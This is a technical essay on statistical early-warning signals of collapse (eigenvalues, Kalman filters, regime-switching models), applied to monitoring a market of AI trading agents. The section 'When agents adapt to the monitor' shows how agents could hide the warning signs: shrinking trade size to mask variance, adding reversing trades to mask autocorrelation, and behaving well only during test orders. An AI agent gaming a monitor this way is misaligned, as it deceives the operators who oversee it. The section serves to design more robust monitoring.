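A yeast experiment shows how adaptation can hide a loss of stability. "Producers" make an enzyme that breaks down table sugar, but 99% of the resulting simple sugars drift away and feed other cells. "Freeloaders" eat these sugars without making the enzyme. Sanchez and Gore (2013), in *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics*, found that after freeloaders spread, the population was less than 10% smaller but could survive only a smaller shock. (No single cell changes its strategy here. The population adapts because one strain outgrows the other.)

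In *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse*, Chen, Sanchez and colleagues (2013) diluted mixed cultures of producers and freeloaders every day, which acts like a death rate. They used eight dilution factors from 50 to 1,600, with 30 cultures at each, and the population collapsed at a factor of about 2,000. The number of producers was highest close to the collapse, because they had fewer freeloaders to compete with. By analogy, a growing number of stabilising agents would not prove that a market is safe.

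The two strains rose and fell in linked cycles, so Chen and colleagues estimated the matrix that relates the strains' densities on one day to their densities on the next. The size of its largest eigenvalue, q, approached 1 near the collapse, as critical slowing down predicts. The variability of each strain across replicate cultures also rose. But the lag-1 autocorrelation and return time of a single strain did not increase significantly, although both had risen in earlier experiments with producers alone.

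The cycles help explain this. At a dilution factor of 1,333, q was about 0.83 and the cycle advanced by 39° a day. The lag-1 autocorrelation of a second-order autoregressive series with these values is 2q·cos(39°)/(1 + q²) = 0.76, and it rises only to 0.78 at the tipping point. When agents react to one another, a monitor should therefore track several groups together, as the CHASM detector does with its matrix.

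### Adding body size to the warning index

Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, tested whether trait data improve warnings of collapse. They kept *Didinium nasutum*, a single-celled predator, in small tubes and gave it 300 prey cells a day. They then cut the food steadily to zero over 10, 15 or 20 days in three groups and left it unchanged in a control group. Every day they counted the predators in a sample and measured their width. They started 60 populations, of which 37 became established, including 11 controls.

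They combined the measurements into one index:

1. Calculate five indicators from abundance, such as autocorrelation and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Add the mean and the standard deviation of body size.
2. From each indicator, subtract its long-run average and divide by its long-run standard deviation.
3. Add up the chosen indicators.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum is two standard deviations above its running mean.

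Clements and Ozgul tried all 127 combinations of the seven indicators and scored each by its share of correct alarms minus its share of false ones. The best scored about 0.7 when food declined slowly and 0.6 when it declined fast. The most robust combination was the coefficient of variation of abundance with both measures of body size. At this threshold, about 10% of alarms were false, compared with over 50% at one standard deviation.

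Body size appeared in 85% of the most reliable combinations, modestly more than the 76% expected by chance (96 of the 127 possible combinations include it). At the lower threshold it appeared in about 60%, which is less than expected by chance. The top scores are also probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of 127 combinations using only 37 populations.

A live monitor would also need a different alarm rule. Clements and Ozgul note that even a stable system will eventually cross a fixed threshold. If readings are independent and Gaussian, about one in 44 crosses it, so an hourly monitor would raise a false alarm roughly every two days.

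Arkilanian and colleagues used the three groups with declining food to study how much data such signals need. They also simulated harvested populations, in which abundance signals needed about five generations of data when harvesting pressure rose at a moderate pace and about ten when it rose fast. With fewer than ten generations under fast harvesting, Kendall's τ averaged near zero and about half the collapses came without a rising indicator, which is no better than chance. Sampling more often made little consistent difference, which agrees with the earlier calculation for markets.

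In the real populations, abundance signals mostly failed even with the full record of 10 to 12.5 generations. Adding body size, with its sign reversed because stressed cells shrink, gave a positive trend at nearly every record length. However, the analysis left out the control group, so it shows that body size responds quickly to starvation but gives no false alarm rate. Cells with less food can be expected to shrink whether or not their population is about to collapse.

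Advice given in generations also needs care because it depends on the generation time assumed. Clements and Ozgul equate their warning time of up to 10 days with about 20 generations, but the two-day generation time that Arkilanian and colleagues use would make it five.

### Speed, then size, then numbers

Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high-throughput ecological experiment*, followed the behaviour of individual cells as well. A robotic camera filmed 30 populations of *Paramecium caudatum* every three hours, or about eight times per generation. Ten populations received a little more toxic copper each day, ten received five predatory flatworms all at once, and ten were controls. In the copper group, the measurements diverged from the controls in this order:

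| Measurement | Hours after the copper began |
|---|---|
| Swimming speed fell | 73 |
| Body length fell | 91 |
| Coefficient of variation of abundance rose | about 95 |
| Abundance fell | 111 |
| Population collapsed (below 10% of its earlier size) | about 121 |

Speed therefore gave about one generation more warning than the abundance signal. Under a different statistical model, speed changed at 64 hours and length at 72, but their uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. It is therefore less certain that speed changed before length than that both changed before abundance. The coefficient of variation was also only one of three abundance indicators the researchers tried.

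The flatworm populations started to shrink immediately, with no clear change in speed or length beforehand. A trait can therefore warn of one kind of stress and miss another. Cerini and colleagues also excluded two flatworm populations that survived, to avoid confusing changes before a collapse with successful adaptation. That makes sense for describing collapses, but a monitor has to tell the two apart.

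Trait signals may also lose their advantage when different populations interact. In *Community structure determines the predictability of population collapse*, Baruah, Ozgul and Clements (2022) simulated communities of six species with evolving traits and harvested one species at a time until it collapsed. Trait signals were generally less reliable than abundance signals, and abundance signals from the whole community were fairly reliable. Some species gave much better warnings than others, depending on their place in the community. A market of agents that react to one another resembles these communities more than it resembles a single species in a tube.

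### Traits of software agents

A useful trait has to respond to stress, affect λ and be quick to measure. In a market, three candidates are an agent's strategy, its risk limit and its response time, but applying the biology to them is conjecture. Even the direction of the effect is uncertain:

| Trait | Possible measure | How a change could raise λ | How a change could lower λ |
|---|---|---|---|
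| Strategy | Share of orders that push the price back towards normal | More agents buy when the price is low | Agents copy strategies that profit from falling prices |
| Risk limit | Largest position relative to capital | Tighter limits mean fewer forced sales | Tighter limits mean less buying when the price is low |
| Response time | Delay between a price change and an order | Faster agents close the gap sooner | Faster agents all react at once and overshoot |

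Risk limits can destabilise a market even when they make each agent who follows them safer. In the earlier example, λ = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 per hour. If losses lead the bargain hunters to halve their orders while the other agents carry on as before, λ drops to 0.125 per hour and the return time grows from two hours to eight.

*Plasticity in climate change responses* gives a reason to expect agents' traits to be less predictable than those of starving cells. Responses that follow from physics and chemistry, such as faster metabolism in warm water, are similar across species. Evolved responses to cues differ between species and should shorten the period over which forecasts work. Similarly, an overloaded server slows down every agent that uses it, but agents built on different models may react to the same loss in opposite ways.

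Experience alone might also reduce the fluctuations. In Struski and colleagues' auctions, GPT-5.4 mini's prices became more accurate over the rounds. This could be ordinary price discovery rather than a change of strategy, but either way the variance would fall without any change in outside stress.

The main advantage of traits is that they take much less time to measure than φ. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations in a trait can be detected with two independent readings across 1,000 agents, while detecting a rise in φ from 0.7 to 0.8 takes two windows of 14.5 days. The advantage shrinks if agents share a model and therefore vary together. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two agents, the shift would have to be about 0.9 standard deviations to be detectable.

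The operator should compare a trait only within one model version and among the same agents, since an update or new arrivals could also move the average. If the trait moves while λ stays steady, the agents may be compensating for stress, and the operator should check how much further they can adapt. Risk limits that are already close to zero, for example, can't absorb more losses. If the trait and λ both move, adaptation is either too weak to offset the stress or is adding to it. To tell which, the operator can estimate how strongly the same agents pushed the price back towards normal before and after the trait changed.

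Before relying on a trait, the operator should test it in a simulated market, including runs in which the agents come under stress and survive. Without those runs, the operator cannot estimate the trait's false alarm rate.

A simulation could also measure how quickly the population rejects a harmful strategy. Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, added a single cheater to simulated networks of cooperators. As the risk of collapse grew, the cooperators took longer on average to eliminate the cheater. A market version would add one destabilising agent and measure how long others keep copying it, though trading agents may not copy one another as the simulated cooperators do.

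### When agents adapt to the monitor

Agents adapt to an alarm that has consequences, such as a trading halt or higher fees, even if they don't know how the monitor works. If operators shut down strategies that set off alarms, the strategies that remain will be those that avoid alarms, whether or not they stabilise the market. Imbert and colleagues describe a similar process in plankton, where grazers eat the vulnerable algae and leave the resistant ones to multiply.

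Variance is the easiest indicator to mask. A fall in λ from 0.5 to 0.1 per hour would normally raise the variance fivefold, but if agents learn to trade in smaller amounts and σ falls from 1 to 0.45, the variance stays at 1. The lag-1 autocorrelation φ still rises from 0.61 to 0.90, so a monitor that tracks both would detect the decline.

Agents could also mask φ by adding trades that move the price briefly and then reverse. If these add uncorrelated noise with a variance of 0.5, the measured φ falls back to 0.60, almost the healthy value. The ratio of the lag-2 to the lag-1 autocorrelation would still be 0.90, compared with 0.61 in a healthy market. These calculations show only that trading agents could do this.

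Agents may also react to the alarm itself. If they expect a halt, they may sell before it starts, so a false alarm could cause the fall it predicted.

The operator can limit these problems by keeping at least one indicator unpublished and not using it to trigger any action. The event log should record every alarm and intervention, and when agents could first have learned of an alarm rule, so that analysts can treat these times as possible breakpoints. Test orders are harder to defeat, because agents can fake a fast recovery only by pushing the price back. But test orders must look like ordinary ones, or agents may learn to stabilise the price only during tests.

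## Estimating stability while the parameters move

Agents keep adapting, so even a rolling window that contains no model release averages over a changing market. Time-varying models instead estimate a separate φ for each reading, which works only if φ changes little from one reading to the next.

### A model in which φ drifts

The simplest version has two equations:

xₜ = φₜxₜ₋₁ + eₜ

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ + uₜ

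Here x is the price's deviation from normal and e is a shock with variance s². In the second equation, φ follows a random walk, changing each hour by a small random amount u with variance q, the drift variance. Together the equations form a state-space model, in which one equation describes a hidden quantity (φ) and the other links it to the data.

The Kalman filter, the standard algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity, stores an estimate φ̂ and its variance P. After each reading it does the following:

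1. Allow for drift. φ̂ stays the same, but its variance grows to P⁻ = P + q.
2. Predict the new reading as φ̂xₜ₋₁ and calculate the error v = xₜ − φ̂xₜ₋₁.
3. Calculate the gain K = P⁻xₜ₋₁/(P⁻xₜ₋₁² + s²), which sets how far the estimate moves per unit of error.
4. Replace φ̂ with φ̂ + Kv, and P with (1 − Kxₜ₋₁)P⁻.

Suppose φ̂ is 0.70, P is 0.0098 (a standard error of about 0.10), q is 0.0002 and s² is 1. The last price was 2 above normal. Adding q for drift raises P to 0.0100. The filter predicts a price 1.4 above normal, but the actual price is 2.4 above, so the error is 1.0. The gain is 0.0100 × 2/(0.0100 × 4 + 1) = 0.019, so φ̂ rises to 0.719 and P falls to 0.0096.

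If the last price had been only 0.1 above normal, the gain would have been 0.001 and the same error would barely have changed the estimate, because a price already near normal gives almost no information about how fast prices return to it.

### The drift variance acts as a window

The review *Dynamic models to predict health outcomes* describes a shortcut for step 1 that divides P by a forgetting factor instead of adding q. The factor gives old observations less weight. In the example, 0.0098/0.98 is 0.0100, the same result as before.

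With a factor of 0.98, a reading k hours old has a weight of 0.98ᵏ. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.98) = 50, which *Robust adaptive filtering using recursive weighted least squares* calls the memory length. This isn't a hard cut-off, since a reading from 50 hours ago still has 36% of its original weight. The filter matches a rolling window of about 99 readings in both precision and the average age of its data, so it doesn't get more information out of the same record.

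A random walk with drift variance q has a memory of about √((1 − φ²)/q) readings. For φ near 0.7 and hourly data:

| Drift variance q | Memory in readings | Typical drift in φ over 8.5 days | Standard error of φ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.00001 | 230 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.000001 | 710 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the example of 50 endpoints, the average time between model changes is 8.5 days. Estimating φ to within about 0.05 requires assuming that φ typically drifts by no more than about 0.05 over that time. The method replaces the assumption that φ is constant with the assumption that it changes smoothly at a known speed. If φ moves faster than assumed, the standard errors in the table are too small.

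### An abrupt update looks gradual

A release can change φ overnight, but a random walk with a small q gives such a jump almost no probability, so the filter's estimate moves to the new value gradually, over the length of its memory. If φ jumps from 0.6 to 0.8 and the forgetting factor is 0.98, the estimate averages about 0.70 after one day, 0.75 after two and 0.78 after almost four. On a dashboard, the sudden change looks like a market slowly losing stability.

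Antonacci, Barà and colleagues (2023), in *Time-varying information measures*, simulated such jumps to test a method for brain recordings. They switched φ between 0.3 and 0.9 every 833 readings and tracked a measure of predictability calculated from it. With a factor of 0.98, the estimate took about 100 readings to follow a switch, or four days of hourly data. With 0.996 it took about 800, so the estimate caught up just before φ switched back. A factor between 0.97 and 0.98 gave the best compromise between speed and noise in this simulation, but Antonacci and colleagues warn that the best value depends on the data and on how often φ changes.

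When a record is complete, analysts often run the filter backwards as well, so that each estimate also uses later readings. This removes the delay on average but spreads the jump over the time before and after it occurs, so φ seems to rise before the release that caused the change.

One remedy is to widen the uncertainty at each logged release. The forgetting factor can vary over time, so the monitor could divide P by 0.2 instead of 0.98 for that hour. The standard error then jumps from 0.10 to 0.22, and the next readings get much more weight. In the example, the estimate reaches about 0.77 after one day instead of 0.70. If the release may also have moved the normal price, the model needs a step in the price level then too, or the price change will show up in the estimate as slower recovery.

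For unlogged changes, the model can allow occasional large jumps in φ on top of the small drift. Psychologists have a similar problem with emotional inertia, their name for the autocorrelation of a person's mood, which can shift gradually or after a single event. *Inspecting Gradual and Abrupt Changes in Emotion Dynamics* presents an autoregressive model that allows both. The University of Liverpool's *State-space models with change points for regime shift detection* offers code for a related task in ecology, with steps and changes of trend in the level of a series. Another option is to shorten the filter's memory when the data appear to change, much as ADWIN shortens its window. But a few extreme shocks can look like a jump in φ, so all of these methods need enough readings after the jump to confirm it. (If the market keeps returning to the same few modes, discrete switching is a better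 description than drift.)

### Estimating the drift from the data

The user can estimate q from the data. Ives and Dakos (2012), in *Detecting dynamical changes in nonlinear time series using locally linear state‐space models*, fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Their version includes measurement error and lets both the average level and the autoregressive coefficients drift. It also handles several series at once by replacing φ with a matrix of coefficients.

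The test for drift compares the fit of the model with drifting coefficients to that of a model in which only the level moves. No drift means a variance of zero, the lowest value a variance can take, so the standard likelihood-ratio test rejects "no drift" too rarely. With one drifting coefficient, halving the p-value corrects this.

Dakos and colleagues applied the model to their simulated harvested resource. The test clearly favoured a drifting φ (p < 0.0001), and the fitted φ typically moved by 0.015 per step, close to the 0.014 in the example above. The estimate rose towards the collapse with a Kendall's τ of 0.74. The rolling window did better on the same data, with a τ of 0.94, but it required the user to choose a window and a bandwidth.

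The result depended heavily on how many past readings the model used. With three lags instead of one, the τ of the corresponding measure was only 0.16, and the estimate sometimes exceeded 1, which would mean that the resource was already unstable. Yet the two models differed by only 0.8 on the Akaike information criterion, a score that weighs fit against complexity, so the data gave little reason to prefer the model with the strong warning over the one with the weak warning. Dakos and colleagues suggest using the simpler model, which is sensible here because they knew that a collapse was coming, but an operator wouldn't know that.

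### Bayesian versions

A Bayesian model gives a probability distribution for φ at each time, so it can show how likely it is that φ has risen. The University of Washington's *Time-Varying Vector Autogressive State-Space (TVVARSS) models* is an R package that fits a Bayesian version of the model from Ives and Dakos, and its developers use it to study the stability of kelp forests. *Probabilistic multivariate early warning signals* applies a similar approach to several series together, and it detected warnings more reliably than the alternatives in simulations of interacting species.

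Myrvoll-Nilsen, Hallali and Rypdal (2025), in *Bayesian analysis of early warning signals using a time-dependent model*, use a stricter model, in which φ follows a straight line from the start of the record to the end. The alarm sounds if the probability of a positive slope is at least 95%. They simulated 1,000 series for each slope:

| Rise in φ over the record | Alarms with 500 readings | Alarms with 1,000 readings |
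|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 6% |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 43% | 69% |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 91% | 99% |

These rates look better than those calculated earlier for comparing two windows, but the model assumes that the noise strength σ is constant, so it also treats larger hourly shocks as a sign of slower recovery. Near φ = 0.5, about three quarters of the model's information about the slope comes from the size of the shocks and a quarter from the autocorrelation. Using autocorrelation alone, the model would detect the smaller rise in fewer than one in five of the series with 500 readings.

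Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues also describe a variant in which φ is constant up to an estimated break point and changes steadily afterwards. This suits a market that was stable for months before its decline began, but it still doesn't allow φ to jump.

### Regression with a moving equilibrium

In *Estimating the Resilience of Non-Stationary Systems*, Smith and colleagues let the normal level move and keep λ constant within each window. They start from the fact that a price far above normal should fall quickly and one slightly above normal should fall slowly. The slope of this relationship is the recovery rate. If μ(t) is the normal price at time t, the regression is

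(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)/(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = −λxᵢ + m(tᵢ) + noise, with m(t) = λμ(t) + dμ/dt

Here x is the price itself and not its deviation from normal. The procedure is:

1. For each pair of neighbouring readings in the window, divide the change by the time between them.
2. Choose a form for m(t). A constant describes a fixed normal price, a straight line describes a steady drift, and sine and cosine terms describe a daily, weekly or yearly cycle. Smith and colleagues use at least two pairs of these terms, so that the rise and fall of a cycle can have different shapes.
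3. Estimate λ and all the terms of m(t) in one regression, giving less weight to outliers.
4. Correct for the sampling interval Δ with λ = −ln(1 − λ_dΔ)/Δ, where λ_d is the recovery rate from the regression. For the imaginary market with hourly readings, the regression gives 0.39 per hour and the correction turns this into the true 0.5.
5. Calculate a 95% confidence interval. If it includes zero, the data can't rule out that the system has become unstable.

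Fitting everything together widens the interval for λ to account for uncertainty about the normal price, but it may not change the estimate much. With ordinary least squares, removing the same terms in a first regression and estimating λ in a second gives an identical result. Joint fitting mainly improves on more flexible filters, which can remove part of the slow fluctuations along with the season.

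In a simulation with a yearly cycle and an approaching tipping point, the λ estimated with sine and cosine terms closely followed that of a control simulation without seasons. Three common ways of removing the season first gave substantially biased estimates. When Smith and colleagues deleted readings, either at random or in long blocks, their estimates stayed close to those from the full record, because the method uses each pair's own time interval and the gaps don't need to be filled. A market monitor could therefore leave out trading halts and failed recordings.

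Results from real data were more mixed. Satellite records of vegetation showed a slight global tendency towards slower recovery from 2001–2012 to 2013–2025. In a Greenland ice core, λ appeared to fall before many of the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, but much of the apparent fall came from changes in the sampling interval, and the corrected estimates were inconclusive. Changing how often the monitor records prices could produce the same false signal.

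The choice of m(t) affects how a fall in λ can be interpreted, as a surging glacier, one that suddenly speeds up, shows. λ fell steeply before the surge. With only seasonal terms in the model, this could mean that the glacier was accelerating away from its average speed, which would be a kind of warning but not critical slowing down. Adding a quadratic term accounts for the acceleration, so Smith and colleagues interpret any remaining fall as slower recovery. When they pooled measurements along the whole glacier, the signal was similar with and without this term.

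Measurement noise still biases the estimate of λ. The paper describes this bias as downward but also calls the estimate an upper bound. The second description is correct for this regression, because noise makes recovery look faster than it is.

In an agent market, m(t) could also include a step at each logged release, and the estimate could leave out the pair of readings on either side of it. Smith and colleagues tested trends and cycles but not steps. Their method still assumes that λ and σ are constant within each window, which is harder to meet because the window must cover at least one full cycle. In a market with a weekly cycle, the window must be at least a week long, and in the turnover example only 44% of weeks pass without a model change. Pooling many goods could shorten the window needed to estimate λ, but only if the goods recover at the same rate and face similar disturbances,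 and the window would still have to cover a full week.

### Do rotating eigenvectors warn earlier?

With several variables, a matrix describes how each one responds to the others. Its eigenvectors are combinations of variables that recover independently, and its eigenvalues give the speed of each recovery. Ngueuleweu Tiwang (2026) argues in *Eigenvector rotation precedes eigenvalue-based early-warning signals* that the eigenvectors change before the eigenvalues, because a small change in conditions rotates the eigenvectors in proportion to its size but affects the eigenvalues only in proportion to the square of that size.

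The study tracks the relation between two variables with a Kalman filter, using β, the percentage change in one variable that goes with a 1% change in the other. In 284 months of satellite data on temperature and humidity from three regions, β led the lag-1 autocorrelation by 14 to 24 months in five of six comparisons and trailed it by nine months in the sixth. Six simulations gave the following warning times, in steps before the transition:

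| Simulated system | Warning from β | Warning from autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|
| Fold bifurcation | None | 169 |
| Sudden drop in β | 165 | 170 |
| Gradual decline in β | 189 | None |
| Logistic map | 100 | 100 |
| Ocean circulation | 200 | 161 |
| Recovery rate falling to zero | 222 | 69 |

The leads of 39 and 153 steps come from the last two rows. The ocean simulation tips at step 200, so a warning 200 steps earlier came at the very start, before anything could have happened. The last system, as the paper describes it, has only one variable, so it has no relation between variables to lose. An alarm sounds when an indicator first moves two standard deviations from its average, which happens by chance in about one of 22 independent Gaussian readings. The study reports no false alarm rate, so very early alarms may be due to chance alone.

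Much of β's lead in the satellite data could also come from the difference in timing alone. β comes from a filter that also runs backwards and so uses later data, whereas the autocorrelation comes from the previous 24 months and describes conditions about a year earlier. Several of the best-fitting lags are exactly plus or minus 24 months, which suggests that they lie at the edge of the search range and aren't real peaks. The records also contain no known tipping point to warn of.

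It's doubtful that β measures an eigenvector. The published equation, log q = β log T, where q is humidity and T is temperature, has no constant term, so β depends on the units of humidity. A single reading of 300 kelvin and 16 grams of water per kilogram of air gives β = ln 16/ln 300 = 0.49. Ngueuleweu Tiwang reports this value for the tropics and interprets it as the physical link between warmth and humidity. In kilograms per kilogram, the same reading would give −0.72, whereas the physical value is about 18.

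The theory isn't general either. In the imaginary market, λ = c − m, so the recovery rate falls by as much as m rises. It is still worth testing whether relations between variables may change before recovery slows, for example with the kind of model in *Early warnings of critical transitions through vector autoregression* (2026). A fair test would compute both indicators from past data only, give them the same memory and false alarm rate, and include runs without a transition. Ngueuleweu Tiwang also names a permutation test and real forecasts as next steps. Until these tests are done, the reported leads don't justify expecting an extra year of warning.

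### What a short record cannot separate

A flexible model can let φ, the noise and the normal price all move, but a short record doesn't contain enough information to tell them apart. Suppose 200 hourly readings have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.90. The market may have a fixed normal price and a return time of 9.5 hours. Or it may have a return time of 1.4 hours around a normal price that wanders slowly, with its own φ of 0.98 and five times the variance of the fluctuations around it. The autocorrelation at lag 5 would be 0.59 in the first case and 0.76 in the second. With 200 readings, that gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, although the second market recovers almost seven times as fast as the first.

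The ice-core results from Myrvoll-Nilsen and colleagues show the same ambiguity in real data. They analysed the periods before 17 abrupt warmings and found a probable rise in φ before five of them when they modelled the level as a quadratic curve, and before six when they used a more flexible curve. For one warming, the probability that φ had risen was below the alarm threshold with a straight line (85%) and above it with the flexible curve (96%). For another, it was 91% with the straight line and 66% with the quadratic.

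The noise estimate can also be wrong when the estimate of φ is close to correct. In a worked example with 1,000 simulated readings and an outside influence on the series, the model estimated the rise in φ as 0.19, close to the true 0.20. But its 95% interval for the noise scale was 6.3 to 8.1, which excluded the true value of 5. *Anticipating critical transitions in multidimensional systems driven by time- and state-dependent noise* presents a method that can clearly separate a change in the noise from a change in the dynamics, but no method can do this reliably from only a few recoveries.

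The drift variance is also hard to estimate. If φ typically drifts by 0.05 in 8.5 days, that drift is no larger than the standard error of a single estimate of φ from all the readings in that time. Maximum likelihood will then often estimate the drift variance as exactly zero, which may be the result of a short record rather than a constant φ.

The operator therefore has to fix some of these quantities with outside information. The event log can supply the dates of possible steps in the normal price, a comparison of two price feeds can show the amount of measurement noise, and test orders can measure λ directly. For the rest, the operator should choose a few plausible models of the normal price and the noise in advance, and the monitor should show φ with its interval under each. If φ rises only under models that restrict the normal price to a straight line, the operator should first check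 whether the normal price has moved.

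## Using several recurring regimes instead of one baseline

A Markov-switching model suits a market that keeps returning to the same few modes, such as quiet nights and days of heavy news. It gives each mode, or regime, its own parameters and estimates which one the market is in. A slowly drifting φ describes such a market poorly. Suppose φ is 0.6 in calm spells and 0.9 in stressed ones, with hourly shocks of the same size. If long stressed spells grow from 10% of the window to a third of it, a single estimate of φ rises from 0.68 to 0.79, even though the market's behavior within each regime hasn't changed.

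### A hidden regime

In regime k, the price x follows

xₜ = μₖ + φₖ(xₜ₋₁ − μₖ) + eₜ

where μₖ is the regime's normal price and the shocks e have their own variance sₖ². Nobody observes the regime directly. The model assumes that it switches at random, with chances that depend only on the current regime. A transition matrix lists these chances, here per hour:

| From | To calm | To stressed |
|---|---|---|
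| Calm | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Stressed | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A regime that continues with probability p lasts 1/(1 − p) steps on average, so calm spells average 20 hours and stressed ones 10. In the long run, the market is stressed 0.05/(0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3 of the time.

The economist James Hamilton popularized such models. His 1989 paper, *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, found that growth in US output shifts repeatedly between a positive and a negative rate, and that a typical recession permanently lowers output by about 3%. His model measures each reading from the mean of its own regime, so the level jumps as soon as the regime changes. In the equation above, by contrast, the price moves to its new level gradually.

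### Hamilton's filter

The filter updates the probability of each regime after every reading. Suppose the last probabilities were 90% calm and 10% stressed, and both regimes have a normal price of 0 and a shock variance of 1. The price then rises from −4 to −3.6.

1. Predict the regime. The chance of stress is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.135, which leaves 0.865 for calm.
2. Predict the price under each regime: 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 below normal if calm, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 below if stressed.
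3. Calculate the probability density of the actual price under each prediction. It is 0.194 for calm, which missed by 1.2, and 0.399 for stressed.
4. Multiply each density by the probability from step 1. This gives 0.168 and 0.054, a total of 0.222.
5. Divide by the total. The probability of stress is now 24%.

If the price keeps closing only a tenth of the gap each hour, this probability passes 50% on the fourth reading. A rolling window would need days. The filter is faster because it only has to distinguish between two known values of φ, and because this price started far from normal. The usual way to estimate those two values is maximum likelihood, where the likelihood is the product of the totals in step 4 over the whole record.

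*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) compares a simple regime-switching model with the recession dates of the National Bureau of Economic Research. US output grew at an annual rate of 4.5% in the bureau's expansion quarters, and 95% of those quarters were followed by another, which implies that expansions last 20 quarters on average. Fitting the model to output alone, without the bureau's dates, gave nearly the same numbers. The model's recession probabilities, calculated after one more quarter of data arrives, have also tracked the official dates well. But Hamilton began publishing them in real time only in 2005, so by 2016 the real-time record covered a single recession.

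### Stability of the whole

A regime with φ above 1 would make deviations grow without limit if it lasted for ever, yet the market as a whole can be stable. Suppose the market draws its regime afresh every hour, with φ = 1.05 for 30% of the time and 0.6 for the other 70%. If the shocks have variance s² in both regimes, the variance of the price has to satisfy V = (mean of φ²) × V + s². The mean of φ² is

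0.3 × 1.05² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.58

Since this is below 1, the variance is finite, at 2.4s². The lag-1 autocorrelation of the whole series is 0.735, which looks like an ordinary return time of about three hours and does not reveal the unstable regime.

Longer stays change this. In the table, the market still spends 30% of its time in the unstable regime, but in fewer and longer visits:

| Average stay in the unstable regime | Largest eigenvalue | Variance (s² = 1) |
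|---|---|---|
| 1.4 hours (independent switching) | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| 2 hours | 0.66 | 2.7 |
| 5 hours | 0.89 | 5.1 |
| 10 hours | 0.99 | 73 |
| 20 hours | 1.05 | Infinite |

Each extra hour in the unstable regime multiplies the squared deviation by about 1.10, and the chance that the visit lasts another hour is p. If p is above roughly 0.91, the rare long visits contribute more than the common short ones, and the average squared deviation grows without limit. In this example, that threshold corresponds to an average stay of about 10.5 hours.

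The eigenvalue in the table comes from the general condition. Tai (2026), in *Spectral Characterisation of Covariance Existence in Markov-Switching Affine Recurrences*, proves that if every regime has some noise, the variance is finite exactly when the matrix with entries pᵢⱼφⱼ² has a largest eigenvalue below 1. Here pᵢⱼ is the chance of moving from regime i to regime j. (With several variables, products of matrix entries replace φ².)

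In one of Tai's examples, φ is 1.5 for an eleventh of the time and 0.5 otherwise. The variance would be finite if the switching were independent from step to step, but visits to 1.5 last five steps on average, which makes it infinite. Typical deviations still die away, so most stretches of data look stable. The sample variance never settles, however, because an occasional long visit changes it sharply even in a long record. A real market can't have infinite variance, since agents run out of money or somebody halts trading, so an operator would instead see rare, very large excursions.

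Checking φ within each regime is also not enough, because doubling the average stay from 5 to 10 hours raises the variance 14-fold without changing φ in either regime.

### Comparing like with like

The most direct use of the model is to compare today's stressed hours with earlier stressed hours, weighting each pair of readings by the probability that the market was stressed. This removes the false alarm in the opening example, but collecting enough data takes longer. Suppose φ in the stressed regime rises from 0.9 to 0.95, which doubles the return time. A monitor needs about 460 stressed readings before the change and 460 after it to detect this. If the market is stressed a third of the time, that takes 58 days on each side, and the turnover example has about seven model changes in 58 days.

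Mulliner, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Regimes*, look for the past dates when a set of economic variables had values most similar to today's, and base investment decisions on what happened after those dates. This avoids the need for fixed regimes. A market operator could select comparison periods by trading volume, volatility and the mix of model versions, but only if similar conditions have occurred before.

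There is decent evidence that regimes in financial data correspond to something real. *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026) fits three regimes to market data, with annual stock volatility of 9.4%, 18.1% and 44.4% in the training period. Over 5,018 days, an official US index of financial stress had median values of −2.38, −0.11 and 4.89 in these regimes. Some agreement was inevitable, because the paper labels the regime with the highest expected volatility "Crisis" and the stress index is built from market prices. The regimes also ranked in the same order on the part of the index that measures funding stress, which is better evidence because the model did not use that part.

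A regime's name can be misleading. In *ASRI* (2026), a risk index for cryptocurrency markets, the "Crisis" regime covers 23.8% of the sample and has a persistence of 0.980, or an average stay of 50 steps. Most of that time isn't a crisis, because the regime includes both short spikes and the recoveries after them. The paper treats its regimes as a description of the data rather than as separate processes.

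### Watching the transition matrix

The other use of regimes is to track whether the market enters a dangerous one more often, stays there longer or reaches it by a new path. Comparisons within regimes ignore this information, but transitions are much rarer than readings. If the market entered the stressed regime 12 times last year and 24 times this year, the difference is 12/√(12 + 24), or two standard errors. At these rates, it takes two years of data to detect a doubling.

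A transition between regimes that has not been seen before is even harder to interpret. Suppose the market has left the calm regime 30 times and has always entered a busy regime next, never a crisis. The true share of departures that go straight to a crisis could still be nearly 10%, so one such jump is a reason to look at the market but poor evidence that it has changed.

Some models let the probability of switching between regimes depend on other variables. *Stochastic model specification in Markov switching vector error correction models* (2018) reports that the estimated probability of entering a recession rose around the financial crisis of 2008–09 and stayed high from 2012 to 2016, during and after the European debt crisis. The rise at the start of the financial crisis was slight, and the estimates use the whole record, including later data, so a live monitor might not have detected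 it.

In *Multi-regime Markov-switching models with time-varying transition probabilities* (2026), Modée, Li and colleagues tested such models on simulated series of 500 and 1,000 observations with two or three regimes. They recovered the means, variances and transition probabilities reliably, but found it hard to identify what drove the probabilities. An operator could therefore learn that crises have become more likely, but not whether trading volume or a new model version is the reason.

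### Flickering between two states

Shocks can push a noisy system back and forth between two stable states before it settles in the new one. Ecologists call this flickering. It may warn of the noise-driven transitions that critical slowing down misses.

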